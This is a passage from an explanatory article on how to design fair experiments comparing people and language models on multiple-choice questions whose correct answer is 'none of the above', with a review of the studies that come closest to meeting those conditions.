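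Both groups also need the same chance to notice how often NOTA is correct. The simplest way to ensure this is to tell them at the start. Otherwise, the experimenter can give a model the whole test in one conversation, with its earlier answers still in view, or give each person only one question. The second method would work even for an exam whose answer is always NOTA, like the one the Mayo Clinic physicists gave only to models because people would spot the pattern. Getting one answer to each of its 100 questions would take 100 people, who would be easy to find for a test of general knowledge but not for one on radiation physics.

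The instructions should match too, so that both groups either work through the problem in writing or answer at once. The groups should have similar scores on ordinary questions, or the researchers should adjust for the difference. The test also needs enough questions. If a model loses 39 points on 200 questions, the margin of error is about seven or eight points either way. With only a few dozen questions the margin is wider, so the test could show a large difference between people and a model but not a moderate one.

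No published experiment seems to meet all these conditions. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compares people and models on the same reading, history and economics items, but uses the ordinary answer options. Sánchez Salido and colleagues list a comparison with people as future work.

Góral and colleagues came closest. They gave volunteers additions from the same set they used for the models, and they report that the models did worse on average, both on ordinary sums and on those with no correct option. They included only three of these because they expected people to notice a pattern if there were more. But they didn't print NOTA as an option, and the sums were too easy to show what people do when they are unsure. The volunteers also typed their replies into a text box, so they could ignore the options. One volunteer, given 6 + 8 with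 15 and 16 as options A and B, answered "C.14".
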